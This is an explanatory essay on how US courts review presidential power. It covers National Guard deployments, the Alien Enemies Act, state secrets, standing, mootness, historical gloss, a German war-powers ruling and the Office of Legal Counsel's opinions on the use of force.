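Judges can accept a President's account of events and still rule against him if they interpret the statute themselves. In October 2025 Trump called up 300 members of the Illinois National Guard to protect immigration officers around Chicago. Two lower courts rejected his claim of a rebellion there (GBH, 2025). Before the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the government then relied on the statute's third condition, that the President was "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". The government took "regular forces" to mean civilian officers, such as immigration agents.

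The majority thought the phrase probably meant the regular military. On that reading, a President must be unable to enforce the law even with the Army, so the condition probably applies only where the Army could legally do so. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 usually forbids that, and the government had not identified an exception. The majority therefore left the Guard off Chicago's streets without deciding how violent the protests were. It also expressly declined to say whether courts can review a President's findings.

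Justice Samuel Alito, one of three dissenters, saw no basis for rejecting Trump's judgment that civilian officers could not cope. He also complained that the majority had adopted an argument Illinois had given up in the lower courts. The ruling leaves open whether Trump could send regular troops instead, either on his own constitutional authority or under the Insurrection Act, although its reasoning makes both harder, according to Just Security.

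Lawyers had a similar argument over the Alien Enemies Act of 1798. The Act lets the President detain and deport citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, or when a foreign nation or government carries out an "invasion or predatory incursion". On March 14, 2025, Trump invoked it against Venezuelans whom the government considered members of the gang Tren de Aragua. In his proclamation, he described the gang as waging irregular warfare in the United States, partly at the direction of Venezuela's government.

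The government had a precedent for deference. In *Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948), the Supreme Court let the Truman administration deport a German under the act years after the fighting had ended, because it left the political branches to decide when a war is over. But the justices also wrote that courts may interpret the act. In September 2025, a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, did so and blocked removals under the proclamation by two votes to one. The majority largely accepted the facts Trump had declared, but held that encouraging illegal migration is not the modern equivalent of "sending an armed, organized force", as quoted in WBHM's *Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelan gang members, appeals*. Judge Andrew Oldham dissented, calling the ruling contrary to 200 years of precedent on foreign affairs.

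Courts have a stronger reason to defer to a President on facts than on what a statute means. A President has intelligence reports that judges lack and may have to act before anyone can check them. But Congress put the words "invasion" and "rebellion" in these statutes to limit when a President may use the powers they grant, and those words limit very little if the President also decides what they mean.

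### Evidence the government will not release

A judge who is willing to examine the facts may not get to see them. The state secrets privilege lets the government withhold evidence whose disclosure would endanger national security. Its modern form comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). In 1948 an Air Force bomber testing secret electronic equipment crashed in Georgia, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. When they asked for the accident report, the Air Force refused, saying that releasing it would harm national security.

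The Supreme Court accepted the refusal. It held that the head of the department must claim the privilege personally and that a judge must decide whether the claim is justified, examining it more closely when the plaintiff badly needs the evidence. But the judge should not insist on reading the document if the circumstances show a reasonable danger to national security. In *Reynolds* the justices never read the report. The widows settled for less than the trial judge had awarded them.

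The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and the daughter of one of the dead men found it in 2000. It described maintenance failures and gave no details of the secret equipment. The families tried to reopen the case, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the Court. An appeals court refused in 2005 because the Air Force could have meant that information about the aircraft and its mission was sensitive. Even if it did mean that, the Supreme Court had created the privilege without checking whether the report contained a secret.

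The privilege can also cover widely known facts. The CIA held Abu Zubaydah, a Palestinian whom it wrongly believed to be a senior al-Qaeda leader, at secret prisons abroad and waterboarded him at least 83 times in a month. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2014 that one of the prisons had been in Poland. Zubaydah asked an American court to order two CIA contractors to give evidence for a Polish criminal investigation. The government replied that foreign intelligence services cooperate only if they can trust the United States never to confirm what they did together.

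In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court agreed with the government and ordered the lower court to dismiss his request. Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting with Justice Sotomayor, thought judges should not pretend not to know what everyone knew, and suspected that the government wanted to avoid embarrassment. The Court decided only that Zubaydah could not use an American court to collect this evidence, because it had not been asked whether the CIA had broken the law.

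### People who cannot prove they were watched

Secrecy can also prevent a plaintiff from proving standing. In 2008 Congress let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target, even when they were talking to Americans. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who often spoke to people likely to be targets argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Some had started flying abroad to talk to their contacts in person.

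In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that the plaintiffs could not sue because the harm they feared was not "certainly impending". For that harm to occur, the government would have to target one of their contacts, use the challenged law rather than another, get approval from a special court, succeed in intercepting something, and capture the plaintiffs' own communications. The majority called the cost of flying to meet contacts in person self-inflicted. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought the government was very likely to intercept some of their calls. The plaintiffs could not prove it because the list of targets was secret.

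The majority wrote that its ruling did not put the law beyond review, because prosecutors had to tell defendants when they used evidence obtained under it. The government's lawyer had told the justices the same thing, but prosecutors were later found not to have been doing so. The Justice Department changed its practice in 2013, and judges in criminal cases then ruled on whether the surveillance was legal. Appeals courts mostly upheld the collection of the messages, but in a ruling released in January 2025, a trial judge in Brooklyn held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching the stored messages for an American resident's communications without a warrant.

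A leak also let plaintiffs show they had standing. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, gave journalists a secret court order requiring Verizon to hand over its customers' phone records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could show that the government had its records. In 2015 an appeals court in New York ruled that the statute the government relied on did not authorize the program. The government had been collecting such records under that statute since 2006.

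Proof that surveillance takes place does not always get a plaintiff a ruling on whether it is legal. The foundation that runs Wikipedia argued that it communicates with so many people that the government must be intercepting some of its traffic, and in 2017 an appeals court let its case go ahead. In 2021 the same court ended the case because the government could not defend itself without revealing state secrets.

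### Money that Congress ordered spent

The organizations that sued over foreign aid in 2025 could easily show an injury. On the first day of his second term, Trump paused aid that Congress had funded, and the organizations lost grants for health and development work. In March, Judge Amir Ali ordered the administration to make the money available. In August, in *Global Health Council v. Trump*, the appeals court in Washington set aside his order 2–1 because the organizations had no cause of action, a legal right to bring their claim to court.

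A law that orders the government to spend money binds the President whether or not anyone can sue over it. To enforce it, a plaintiff needs some other legal rule that allows the suit. Lawyers in these cases argue about three:

- The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 requires a President to release appropriated money unless Congress agrees to cancel it. It lets the Comptroller General sue, but gives no such right to the people who would have received the money.
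- The Administrative Procedure Act lets people harmed by an agency's decision sue, unless another statute rules that out.
- Courts sometimes allow a suit based directly on the Constitution, as they did when steel companies challenged President Truman in *Youngstown*.

The appeals judges treated the organizations' constitutional claim as a claim that the President had violated spending statutes. They relied on *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), a challenge to the closing of a Philadelphia naval shipyard, in which the Supreme Court held that a President who exceeds his authority under a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution as well. Joshi, Sansone and colleagues (2026) reply that a single act can do both, in *Brief for Amicus Curiae Public Citizen Supporting Appellees and Affirmance*, which an advocacy group filed in a related case. If the judges were right, the government could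 defeat a constitutional claim just by saying that a statute authorized its action. In 2025 two other panels of the same court used similar reasoning in cases about environmental grants and a consumer protection agency. The full court vacated both of those decisions, but not *Global Health Council*, and scheduled the grants case for argument in February 2026.

The appeals court amended its opinion to leave room for a claim under the Administrative Procedure Act, and in September 2025 Ali ordered the administration to spend the money before it expired at the end of the month. Trump had asked Congress in late August to cancel about $4 billion of it. The 1974 act lets a President hold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a request, so this money would expire during the wait even if Congress did nothing. The administration pointed out that the act sets no deadline for requests, but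 the Government Accountability Office, which the Comptroller General heads, considers the tactic illegal.

On September 26, in *Department of State v. AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition*, the Supreme Court suspended Ali's order for the $4 billion. The majority thought the government had made a sufficient case that the 1974 act rules out private suits under the Administrative Procedure Act. It also thought an order to spend would harm foreign policy more than a stay would harm the organizations, but said this was not a final decision. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for three dissenters, pointed to a clause under which the act does not affect anyone's claims in litigation over withheld money. That clause seems hard to reconcile with the majority's reading, and the majority did not explain in its short order how to do so. If the majority is right, only the Comptroller General can enforce this part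 of Congress's power over spending in court.

Some plaintiffs have a right to sue but do so in the wrong court. In April 2025 the Supreme Court said that a suit by states seeking cancelled teacher-training grants probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money for a broken contract but generally cannot order an agency to drop a policy, so a plaintiff could be paid without learning whether the policy was lawful.

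### Disputes that end before the ruling

The suits over Trump's hotels lasted all four years of his first term. The constitutional clause on foreign presents also covers "emoluments", and the main legal question was what that word means. The government argued that it means payment for an official's services, so a diplomat who paid the normal price for a room had not given Trump an emolument. Maryland and the District of Columbia argued in their own suit that it covers any profit. One trial judge agreed with them in 2018, and another did so in 2019 in the suit by members of Congress.

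No appeals court decided who was right, because the appeals were about whether the plaintiffs could sue. Five days after Trump left office in January 2021, the Supreme Court declared the two remaining cases moot and vacated the appeals courts' rulings that had let them continue. Courts usually do this when a case becomes moot on appeal, so that a party is not bound by a ruling it had no chance to overturn. As a result, when Trump returned to office in 2025, his opponents could not cite those rulings as binding precedent.

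The government can also make a case moot by its own actions. After losing the Alien Enemies Act case before the Fifth Circuit panel, the administration asked the full Fifth Circuit to rehear it instead of going to the Supreme Court, and the full court vacated the panel's decision. The judges learned after the argument that the government had deported all three named plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law, as the Supreme Court had said it could. On August 13, 2026, the full court dismissed the appeal as moot in *W.M.M. v. Trump* (Elrod, 2026). Judge James Ho agreed but would have ruled for Trump anyway, reasoning that judges must defer to a President who declares an invasion.

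The law professor Steve Vladeck thinks the government deliberately avoided a ruling because it expected to lose. He notes that, as far as anyone can tell, it has deported nobody under the act since March 15, 2025. That was largely because the Supreme Court required that detainees get notice and a chance to go to court first. But no binding precedent prevents this administration or a later one from using the proclamation again. The government also dropped its appeal over Portland (Wilson, 2026, *Trump administration asks court to drop its appeal over Oregon National Guard*). The trial judge's permanent ban on the deployment stayed in force, but no appeals court ruled on it.

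Courts have some protection against this. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken an American off the No Fly List and asked the courts to dismiss his case. The Supreme Court unanimously refused because the government had not shown that it would never put him back on. Claims for damages, such as the one over the boat strike, also usually survive. In the Fifth Circuit, however, nobody argued that any exception to mootness applied.

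A stay, an order that suspends a lower court's ruling during an appeal, can let the government finish an action before judges decide whether that action is lawful. The Supreme Court suspended the foreign-aid order four days before the money expired. Judges also rule on stays quickly and sometimes on untested evidence. In the ballroom case, the government supported its request with ten declarations that the lower courts had not seen.

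In June 2025, the Ninth Circuit let Trump keep the Guard in Los Angeles, holding that he had probably acted lawfully. The next day, The Washington Times (2025) noted that the deployment might be over before any final ruling. The troops left the city on December 15, 2025, according to States United's *Backgrounder*. In October 2026, the court held in the same appeal that Trump had probably acted unlawfully, but by then the order he had appealed could no longer bring the troops home.

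## Can an act be unlawful if no court will ever say so?

The Ninth Circuit ruled twice on the same call-up of the California National Guard and reached opposite conclusions, though neither the statute nor the events in Los Angeles had changed in between. If the later ruling is right, the call-up was already unlawful on the day Trump ordered it. It would have been just as unlawful if the case had become moot before that ruling.

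Some think that a constitutional rule binds officials whether or not a court enforces it, so an act can be unlawful even if no court will say so. Others reply that when courts seem to stay out of a dispute, they have often decided it by finding that the President had the power to act. A more sceptical view is that legality is whatever the officials with the last word accept, so an act they all treat as lawful cannot be unlawful.

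### Rules that reach further than the courts

The constitutional scholar Lawrence Sager developed the first of these answers in a 1978 article on underenforced norms, constitutional rules that require more of officials than courts will enforce. One of his examples was equal protection. When a state taxes one trade and exempts a similar one, federal judges uphold the tax if they can think of any reasonable purpose for it. They hold back partly because they are unelected and know little about tax policy. These are reasons for judges to leave the tax alone, but they don't show that it treats the two trades fairly.

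Sager therefore separated two reasons why a court might stop short. The constitutional rule itself may go no further, or it may go further but judges are the wrong people to enforce the rest. In the second case, officials still have to obey the rule in full. A legislator who votes for a tax only to punish a rival's donors cannot defend the vote by saying that a court would uphold the tax. As Grove notes, Sager thought that any use of the political-question doctrine presupposes a constitutional norm. Bradley and Morrison (2012) likewise write in *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers* that political-question dismissals can be seen as a form of underenforcement.

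The constitutional text supports Sager. Article VI requires legislators, executive officers and judges to swear to support the Constitution, and Article II tells the President to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Neither duty depends on whether anyone can sue. Justice Kennedy assumed the same thing in the travel ban case when he reminded officials that they must obey the Constitution even where judges do not examine what they do.

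But an oath to support the Constitution does not settle what the Constitution requires. President Carter and Senator Goldwater could sincerely disagree about whether Carter broke his oath by ending the treaty with Taiwan. The oath also does not always entitle officials to act on their own reading of the Constitution. When Captain Nathan Smith argued that fighting the Islamic State without authorization from Congress would violate his oath, the trial judge answered that the oath did not require him to disobey a deployment order that he thought might be illegal (Howe).

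It is also hard to tell how far an underenforced rule extends. Judges seldom explain whether they stopped at the limit of the rule or at the limit of their own competence. Daryl Levinson argued in 1999 that these reasons cannot be cleanly separated, because judges shape constitutional rights with the available remedies in mind. If he is right, there may be no complete rule beyond the part that courts enforce.

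### Dismissals that decide something

Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of foreign relations law, doubted that courts were leaving much of the Constitution unenforced. In "Is There a 'Political Question' Doctrine?" (1976), he reread the decisions that lawyers cited for the doctrine and found that ordinary legal rules explained nearly all of them:

- The Constitution or a statute gave the President or Congress the power to make the decision, so the court accepted it.
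- The act broke no limit that the Constitution contains.
- The limit existed, but it gave the plaintiff no right to object.
- The court withheld an order because it would have done more harm than good, as courts may in any kind of case.

Henkin called the doctrine "deceptive packaging" for these familiar rules. He conceded that the Constitution might contain a few limits judges must never enforce, but courts had found only one, the clause guaranteeing each state a republican government, and he was not sure they had read it correctly.

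If someone had sued in 1979 to make Carter keep recognizing the government in Taiwan, a judge would have dismissed the case. On Henkin's account, the judge would have been applying a rule of constitutional law, that the President decides which governments to recognize, so Carter would have won on the merits. *War Powers and Political Questions* (1977) describes this kind of ruling well: the court finds that a branch may judge its own acts within a broad range, and so decides "in double negative" that the branch has not acted unconstitutionally.

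Henkin's first two explanations mean that the act was lawful. The other two leave the question open, so even on his account a reader has to find out why the court dismissed the case. Some later decisions also fit his approach poorly. In *Rucho*, the Supreme Court refused to review partisan gerrymanders but agreed that they are "incompatible with democratic principles" and wrote that it did not condone them. That is difficult to read as a finding that the legislators had acted within their powers.

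### The scorer's last word

The sceptical answer is related to Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's idea that law is a prediction of what courts will do. When courts won't hear a case, the sceptic looks to the officials who decide instead. On this view, a war is lawful if the President says it is and nobody with authority over him disagrees.

The British philosopher H.L.A. Hart used a ball game to explain what is wrong with this in *The Concept of Law* (1961). At first the players keep score themselves, applying the scoring rule as best they can. Later they appoint a scorer, whose job is to apply the same rule and whose rulings are final. If he miscounts, the wrong score stands, but the players can still correctly say that he made a mistake. Hart contrasted this with "scorer's discretion", a game in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. That scorer can never be wrong,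 but he also has no rule to guide his decisions.

The sceptic therefore confuses a final decision with an infallible one. A lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel who has to advise whether the President may bomb a country cannot find the answer by asking what the Office accepts. The lawyer needs a standard that exists before the advice is given, and if there is one, the advice can be wrong. Hart thought that judges make new law where the existing rules don't settle a case, but *Hart on Judicial Discretion* explains that he denied this turns judging into scorer's discretion.

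The sceptic is still right about some things. The loser must live with the effects of a mistaken final decision. Hart also accepted that players will put up with only so many bad rulings. If the scorer regularly ignored the scoring rule and everyone went along with it, they would in time be playing a different game. Hart's theory of law also depends on official acceptance at its foundation. He argued that every legal system has a "rule of recognition", which names the features that give a "conclusive affirmative indication" (quoted in *In Defense of Hart*) that something is a rule of the system. The rule of recognition exists only because officials generally follow it.

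That takes general acceptance, not just one President's opinion of his own powers. When no court will hear a case, the President is more like a player in a game without a scorer than like Hart's scorer. His call may stand because nobody can overrule it, but the scoring rule still applies to him as it does to the other players.

### A judge, a captain and a treaty

Three cases that courts dismissed, at least partly, as political questions show how the answers divide the field.

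Henkin's account fits *Nixon v. United States*, the case of the impeached judge. The Supreme Court declined to review the Senate's procedure because it interpreted the impeachment clause as leaving the choice of procedure to the Senate, so Nixon lost on something close to the merits.

*Smith v. Obama* is better described as underenforcement. The trial judge's worry about making military judgments is a reason for judges to stay out, but it doesn't suggest that the President needed no authorization. The government argued that it had authorization, while denying that the court could decide. It relied on the 2001 law on the September 11 attacks, a 2002 law on Iraq, and votes to fund the campaign in 2015 and 2016. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, so this alone proves little. But as Howe recounts, the Trump administration also defended the campaign under the 2001 law in a letter to the chairman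 of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and in testimony to the committee, where it was not trying to win a lawsuit.

The sceptical answer comes closest to being right in *Goldwater v. Carter*. In 1979 nobody could say with confidence whether a President could end a treaty alone. Justice Powell, who wanted Congress to take a stand first, wrote that if it would not confront the President, "it is not our task to do so". Presidents went on ending treaties, and in 2001 Justice Department lawyers advising on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty wrote that Congress seemed "for the most part to have acquiesced" (quoted by Bradley and Morrison). The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, publishes summaries of the law that courts often follow. In 2018 it stated that the President has this power according to established practice. If that is correct, much of the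 support for the power comes from what officials did after the Supreme Court declined to rule.

### How practice changes the Constitution's meaning

A practice that one branch has followed openly for a long time, without challenge from the branch whose powers it affects, can change how judges and officials read the Constitution. Lawyers call this historical gloss.

The term comes from Justice Felix Frankfurter's opinion in *Youngstown*. President Truman's lawyers had defended his seizure of the steel mills by citing earlier presidential seizures. The trial judge dismissed these as "repetitive, unchallenged, illegal acts" that could not make a later one legal. Frankfurter also voted against Truman, but he thought that practice could count if it was systematic and unbroken, if Congress had long known about it, and if nobody had questioned it before. Truman's examples failed this test because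 Frankfurter found only three comparable seizures, all from the second half of 1941, and, as Bradley and Siegel (2020) quote him, no "long-continued acquiescence of Congress". Justice Jackson added that congressional inaction may "enable, if not invite" a President to act alone.

Frankfurter had in mind *United States v. Midwest Oil*, a 1915 case. Congress had declared certain public lands open to anyone who wanted to look for oil. In 1909 President William Howard Taft closed more than three million acres of them to save fuel for the navy. No statute gave him that power. But Presidents had withdrawn public land from private claims at least 252 times, and Congress had known about it and never objected. The Supreme Court upheld the order on that basis. If the first withdrawal had reached the Court, the President who made it might well have lost.

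The fullest modern example is *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014). The Constitution lets the President fill vacancies without the Senate's consent during "the Recess of the Senate", and lawyers disputed whether this covered breaks within a session or only those between sessions. In January 2012 President Obama used a three-day break to appoint three members of the National Labor Relations Board. A soft-drink bottler that had lost a case before the board challenged the appointments. All nine justices found them invalid, though not all for the same reasons.

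Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for five justices, thought the clause ambiguous. The Court had not interpreted it in more than 200 years, and he did not want to upset the "compromises and working arrangements" that Presidents and the Senate had reached. Presidents had made thousands of appointments during breaks within sessions, so the majority accepted that power. The majority also based the limit on practice, because Presidents had almost never used breaks shorter than ten days. Justice Scalia, writing for the other four, thought the text clearly forbade appointments within a session. He accused the majority of an "adverse-possession theory of executive authority", referring to the rule that lets squatters become owners if they occupy land openly for long enough.

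Courts can change the law by declining to rule, even though dismissing a case doesn't decide whether the disputed act was lawful. If enough doubtful acts go unjudged, as presidential wars have, and Congress doesn't object, a court that finally reaches the merits may hesitate to disturb a long-standing practice. An act could then be unlawful when a President first did it and lawful when a successor repeated it decades later, with no amendment, statute or judgment in between.

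Courts do not always defer to past practice. In *INS v. Chadha*, the Supreme Court struck down a procedure that Congress had written into hundreds of provisions since the 1930s, because the justices thought the constitutional text was clear. Eleven Presidents had also objected to the procedure. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Court rejected President George W. Bush's attempt to make state courts comply with a ruling of the International Court of Justice, partly because no President had done such a thing before. Bradley and Morrison conclude that the clearer the other evidence of a clause's meaning, the more historical practice it takes for judges to depart from that meaning. They add that officials tend to find a text ambiguous when ambiguity helps them.

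### Why silence from Congress proves little

Gloss depends on treating silence as acceptance. James Madison expected ambitious officeholders to defend their branch's powers. If that were true, a Congress that let a practice continue for fifty years would presumably have no objection to it.

Bradley and Morrison argue that Madison's picture does not fit the modern Congress. A bill to stop a President must get through committees and usually a filibuster before it reaches the veto. Members who put in that work each get only a small share of the benefit, since the power belongs to Congress as a whole. Voters care more about results than about which branch has which power, and members of the President's party rarely want to weaken him. A President has none of these problems, and he has lawyers whose job includes watching for intrusions on his office.

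In 2011 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that President Obama could bomb Libya without a vote of Congress. It listed earlier operations, including the intervention in Haiti in 1994 and the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, as evidence of an understanding between Congress and the executive. But after troops went to Haiti, Congress passed a resolution saying that President Clinton should have sought its approval, and Clinton signed it. In 1999 a bill to authorize the bombing failed in the House on a tie vote of 213 to 213. Bradley and Morrison think these two precedents offer little if any support for the claim that Congress had acquiesced. They say a list of similar operations is not enough, because this kind of gloss also depends on how Congress responded.

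Bradley and Morrison would keep the idea of acquiescence but demand better evidence of it. They think judges and executive lawyers should look at hearings and at resolutions that do not bind the President, and should give more weight to practices that both parties have followed. A few complaints should not defeat a practice that congressional leaders accepted for decades. By that standard, the June 2026 resolution on Iran is evidence against acquiescence. Bradley and Morrison would give very heavy weight to any law Congress passes to restrict the President, because such laws are so hard to pass.

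Bradley and Morrison's criticism also undermines Powell's reason for dismissing *Goldwater*. If Congress often cannot defend itself, courts have a stronger reason to hear such cases. But Bradley and Morrison do not want to discard historical practice altogether. The Constitution describes the President's powers in a few sentences and judges have rarely interpreted them, so an interpreter who ignored practice might have almost nothing else to rely on.

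### What happened when a German court ruled

American judges who dismiss war-powers cases often say that no legal standard exists for deciding them. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has decided such cases since 1994, when it ruled on German participation in operations in Somalia, over Bosnia and in the Adriatic. It held that armed deployments normally need the prior approval of the Bundestag, the German parliament. The German constitution has no clause that requires a parliamentary vote on every deployment, but the judges inferred the rule from its defence provisions as a whole and from German constitutional tradition since 1918.

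The court had earlier been less willing. In its 1984 and 1987 decisions on Pershing missiles and chemical weapons, it stressed the government's primacy in foreign policy, according to *Parlamentsheer unter exekutivem Befehl* (2008), a short Bundestag research note.

A harder case arose in 2003, when Turkey asked its NATO allies for protection as the United States prepared to invade Iraq. NATO sent AWACS aircraft, unarmed radar planes that can direct fighters to their targets. Germans made up about a third of the crews and took part in all 105 missions. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder called the flights routine and did not ask parliament to vote on them. The Free Democrats, an opposition party, introduced a motion saying he had to. The motion failed by 303 votes to 274, and the party sued.

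The government argued that parliament's approval was needed only for the actual use of force, that the flights were purely defensive, and that the constitution leaves the executive broad freedom in foreign affairs. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled against it in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008*. The judges asked whether there was a concrete expectation that German soldiers would become involved in armed conflict. This required tangible evidence of danger, and the involvement had to be close at hand. A mere possibility was not enough, since any military operation carries one.

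They then applied this test to the facts. Iraq had threatened every American ally in the region. By March 20, 2003, NATO had authorized its forces to attack aircraft that entered Turkish airspace with clearly hostile intent. A German general testified that surveillance had increased from 8–10 hours a day to 24, and that the crews would have passed on information for shooting down attackers. Whether the crews entered combat depended only on whether Iraq attacked, so the flights needed a vote even though nobody fired a shot.

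The court independently reviewed the government's prediction. It gave the executive no latitude except temporarily in an emergency, and held that doubtful cases should be resolved in parliament's favor. It also refused to treat the Bundestag's vote against the motion as a waiver of its rights. The judges reasoned that in a parliamentary system the majority supports the government, so the minority must be able to assert parliament's rights even when the majority does not want to. Bradley and Morrison's critique would suggest the same answer for a Congress controlled by the President's party.

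These rulings make it hard to argue that judges can find no workable standard. The War Powers Resolution applies when "imminent involvement in hostilities is clearly indicated by the circumstances", a standard similar to the German test and about as precise. The German question, like the one Howe thinks American courts should answer, was who had to approve the operation. The judges could answer it without deciding whether protecting Turkey was wise.

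American judges could still reply that the German court created much of the standard it applied, and that German law gives parliamentary groups a right to sue that members of Congress lack. The German judges were also cautious while the flights continued. On March 25, 2003, the Federal Constitutional Court (2003) refused to order an immediate vote after weighing the possible consequences of intervening. It declared the violation five years later, after the flights had ended.

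## Who decides what is lawful when courts do not?

Germany's government had to defend the radar flights before judges, even though the ruling came five years later. An American President who uses force abroad usually has to satisfy only lawyers who work for him. The most important are the roughly two dozen in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). Inspectors general, military lawyers and Congress's auditors also judge whether the executive is obeying the law, but they have little power to stop it from breaking the law.

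### How the Office of Legal Counsel works

The Judiciary Act of 1789 made the Attorney General the legal adviser to the President and the heads of departments. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) now gives most of that advice. It may advise only the executive branch, according to its *Best Practices for OLC Opinions* (2005).

Requests for legal opinions from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) usually come from the White House counsel or an agency's top lawyer, who may want to settle a dispute between agencies or check whether a risky plan is legal. OLC takes the facts from whoever asked, invites the views of other agencies with an interest, and has a second senior lawyer review the draft. Nobody in this process represents Congress or the people the plan would harm. OLC publishes some of its opinions and keeps many secret.

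Opinions from the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) bind agencies mostly by tradition. In *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* (2026), a senior career lawyer in the office told a federal court under oath that agencies follow OLC on what they may lawfully do by "custom and practice". They then decide for themselves whether to do it. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*, a retired military lawyer could name no rule requiring agencies to obey, but thought that general counsels across the government would find an OLC opinion "very persuasive, if not mandatory". The Attorney General or the President can overrule OLC, and so can a court if the question reaches one.

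Officials also have a personal reason to follow OLC's advice. The Justice Department decides whom to prosecute for federal crimes, and it would struggle to convict someone for doing what its own lawyers had called legal. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder said he would not prosecute interrogators who had acted in good faith and within OLC's advice on the treatment of CIA prisoners. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department's Golden Shield* takes its title from this protection. But OLC cannot require anyone to consult it, and the same article quotes journalist Charlie Savage's report that Trump sidelined the office for most of 2025.

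### The best reading or a reasonable defence

Justice Department lawyers defending the government in court may make any reasonable argument, because an opponent will answer it and a judge will decide. When the department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) gives advice, often no opponent challenges it and no judge reviews it.

In August 2002 the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) advised the White House that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. Jay Bybee, then head of the office and later the Ninth Circuit judge who wrote about the National Guard, signed the memorandum. OLC withdrew it in 2004 after it leaked. A group of former OLC lawyers then published principles for their successors, and OLC adopted much the same standard in a 2010 memorandum to its staff. Its lawyers must give their "best understanding of what the law requires", even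 if that blocks something the administration wants to do. The 2010 memorandum explains that courts are unlikely to settle many of the questions OLC receives, so its advice "may effectively be the final word". That reasoning applies directly to acts that courts cannot review.

Some lawyers would let OLC approve anything for which it can make a reasonable case. They argue that the President swears the oath and answers to the voters, and that an unelected lawyer should not veto a policy that a court might well have upheld. But reasonable lawyers can disagree about most questions hard enough to reach OLC, so under this standard the executive would win nearly all of them. The stricter standard does not remove the problem, since Presidents choose who runs the office and can pick people who sincerely believe in broad presidential power.

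Precedent constrains OLC to some extent. Columbia Law School's *The Role of Precedent in the Office of Legal Counsel* (2010) summarizes a 2010 article by Trevor Morrison, who reviewed opinions published since the Carter administration and found that the office seldom overruled itself. Agencies can therefore plan around its advice, and a new President who wants a different answer has to find lawyers willing to explain why the old one was wrong. OLC does sometimes change its answer under a new President. In January 2021, in the last days of Trump's first term, it concluded that most federal prisoners moved to home confinement because of Covid-19 would have to return to prison when the emergency ended. In December, under President Biden, it concluded that they could stay at home.

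When the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) makes a mistake about war powers, it may go on citing that mistake for decades. A court also follows its own precedents, but a higher court may be able to correct it, and losing parties can ask it to reconsider.

### Force short of "war"

Under OLC's two-part test, a President may use limited force without Congress's approval if the operation serves an important national interest and its expected "nature, scope and duration" keep it below the level of a "war".

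The office developed the test over several operations:

| Year | Operation | What OLC accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Troops to protect food aid in Somalia | Making UN Security Council resolutions effective is an important American interest |
| 1994 | Troops to Haiti | An operation with limited expected fighting is not "war", especially when the country's elected government agrees to it |
| 2011 | Bombing of Libya | Air attacks on a government's forces, without its consent but with UN approval, can fall short of "war" |
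| 2018 | Missile strikes on chemical weapons sites in Syria | The national interest can be important enough without UN approval |
| 2025 | Planned raid to capture Venezuela's president | Seizing a foreign head of state by force can fall short of "war" |

The features that made the early cases easier to justify gradually disappeared. Haiti's elected president had wanted American troops, and the UN had approved the bombing of Libya. The Syrian strikes had neither kind of support, but by then the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) could rely on its earlier opinion on Libya.

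In its Libya opinion, OLC defined war as "prolonged and substantial military engagements", typically ones that expose American personnel to significant risk for a substantial period. That definition, like the administration's argument that the boat strikes are not "hostilities", depends largely on the danger to Americans. The national-interest half of the test has not been much of an obstacle either, since OLC has not found the interest too weak in any published opinion applying the test. The published opinions may be unrepresentative, because a President who is told "no" in private will often drop the plan, leaving OLC little reason to publish.

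Even under this test, a President would almost certainly need Congress's approval for a ground invasion on the scale of the 1991 Gulf War. The test is also stricter than the opinion OLC wrote two weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which, as Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes it, let the President take "whatever actions he deems appropriate" against new terrorist threats.

The Venezuela opinion is a test of how much the limits still matter. OLC completed it on December 23, 2025, eleven days before American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. Pompilio (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, reported that OLC had concluded the force did not rise to the level of war. The administration described the raid as a law enforcement operation. Just Security objected that OLC had relied heavily on the President's own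 determinations, of law as well as fact, in a way it had not before. Maurer (2026), in *This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'*, blamed lawyers who wanted to "get to yes".

### Libya and the meaning of "hostilities"

An operation can be too small to count as a "war" under the Constitution and still involve "hostilities", which trigger the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit. OLC had approved the start of the Libyan bombing because it considered the operation too small to be a war in the constitutional sense.

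As the limit approached in May 2011, President Obama's lawyers disagreed about whether it applied. Caroline Krass, the acting head of OLC, and Jeh Johnson, the Pentagon's general counsel, thought the bombing still amounted to hostilities, so Obama would have to end it or scale it back. The White House counsel, Robert Bauer, and the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, thought it did not, because the American role had become limited. Koh took this position although, as a law professor, he had written a well-known book criticizing how Presidents had taken control of foreign policy. Obama accepted Bauer and Koh's view, and the operation continued until the end of October.

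Normally the White House would have asked OLC to collect everyone's views and give one answer. This time it asked several lawyers for their opinions, and OLC never issued a formal one. Obama therefore rejected OLC's view without having to overrule a written opinion. The White House answered that lawyers often disagree and that all sides had been heard.

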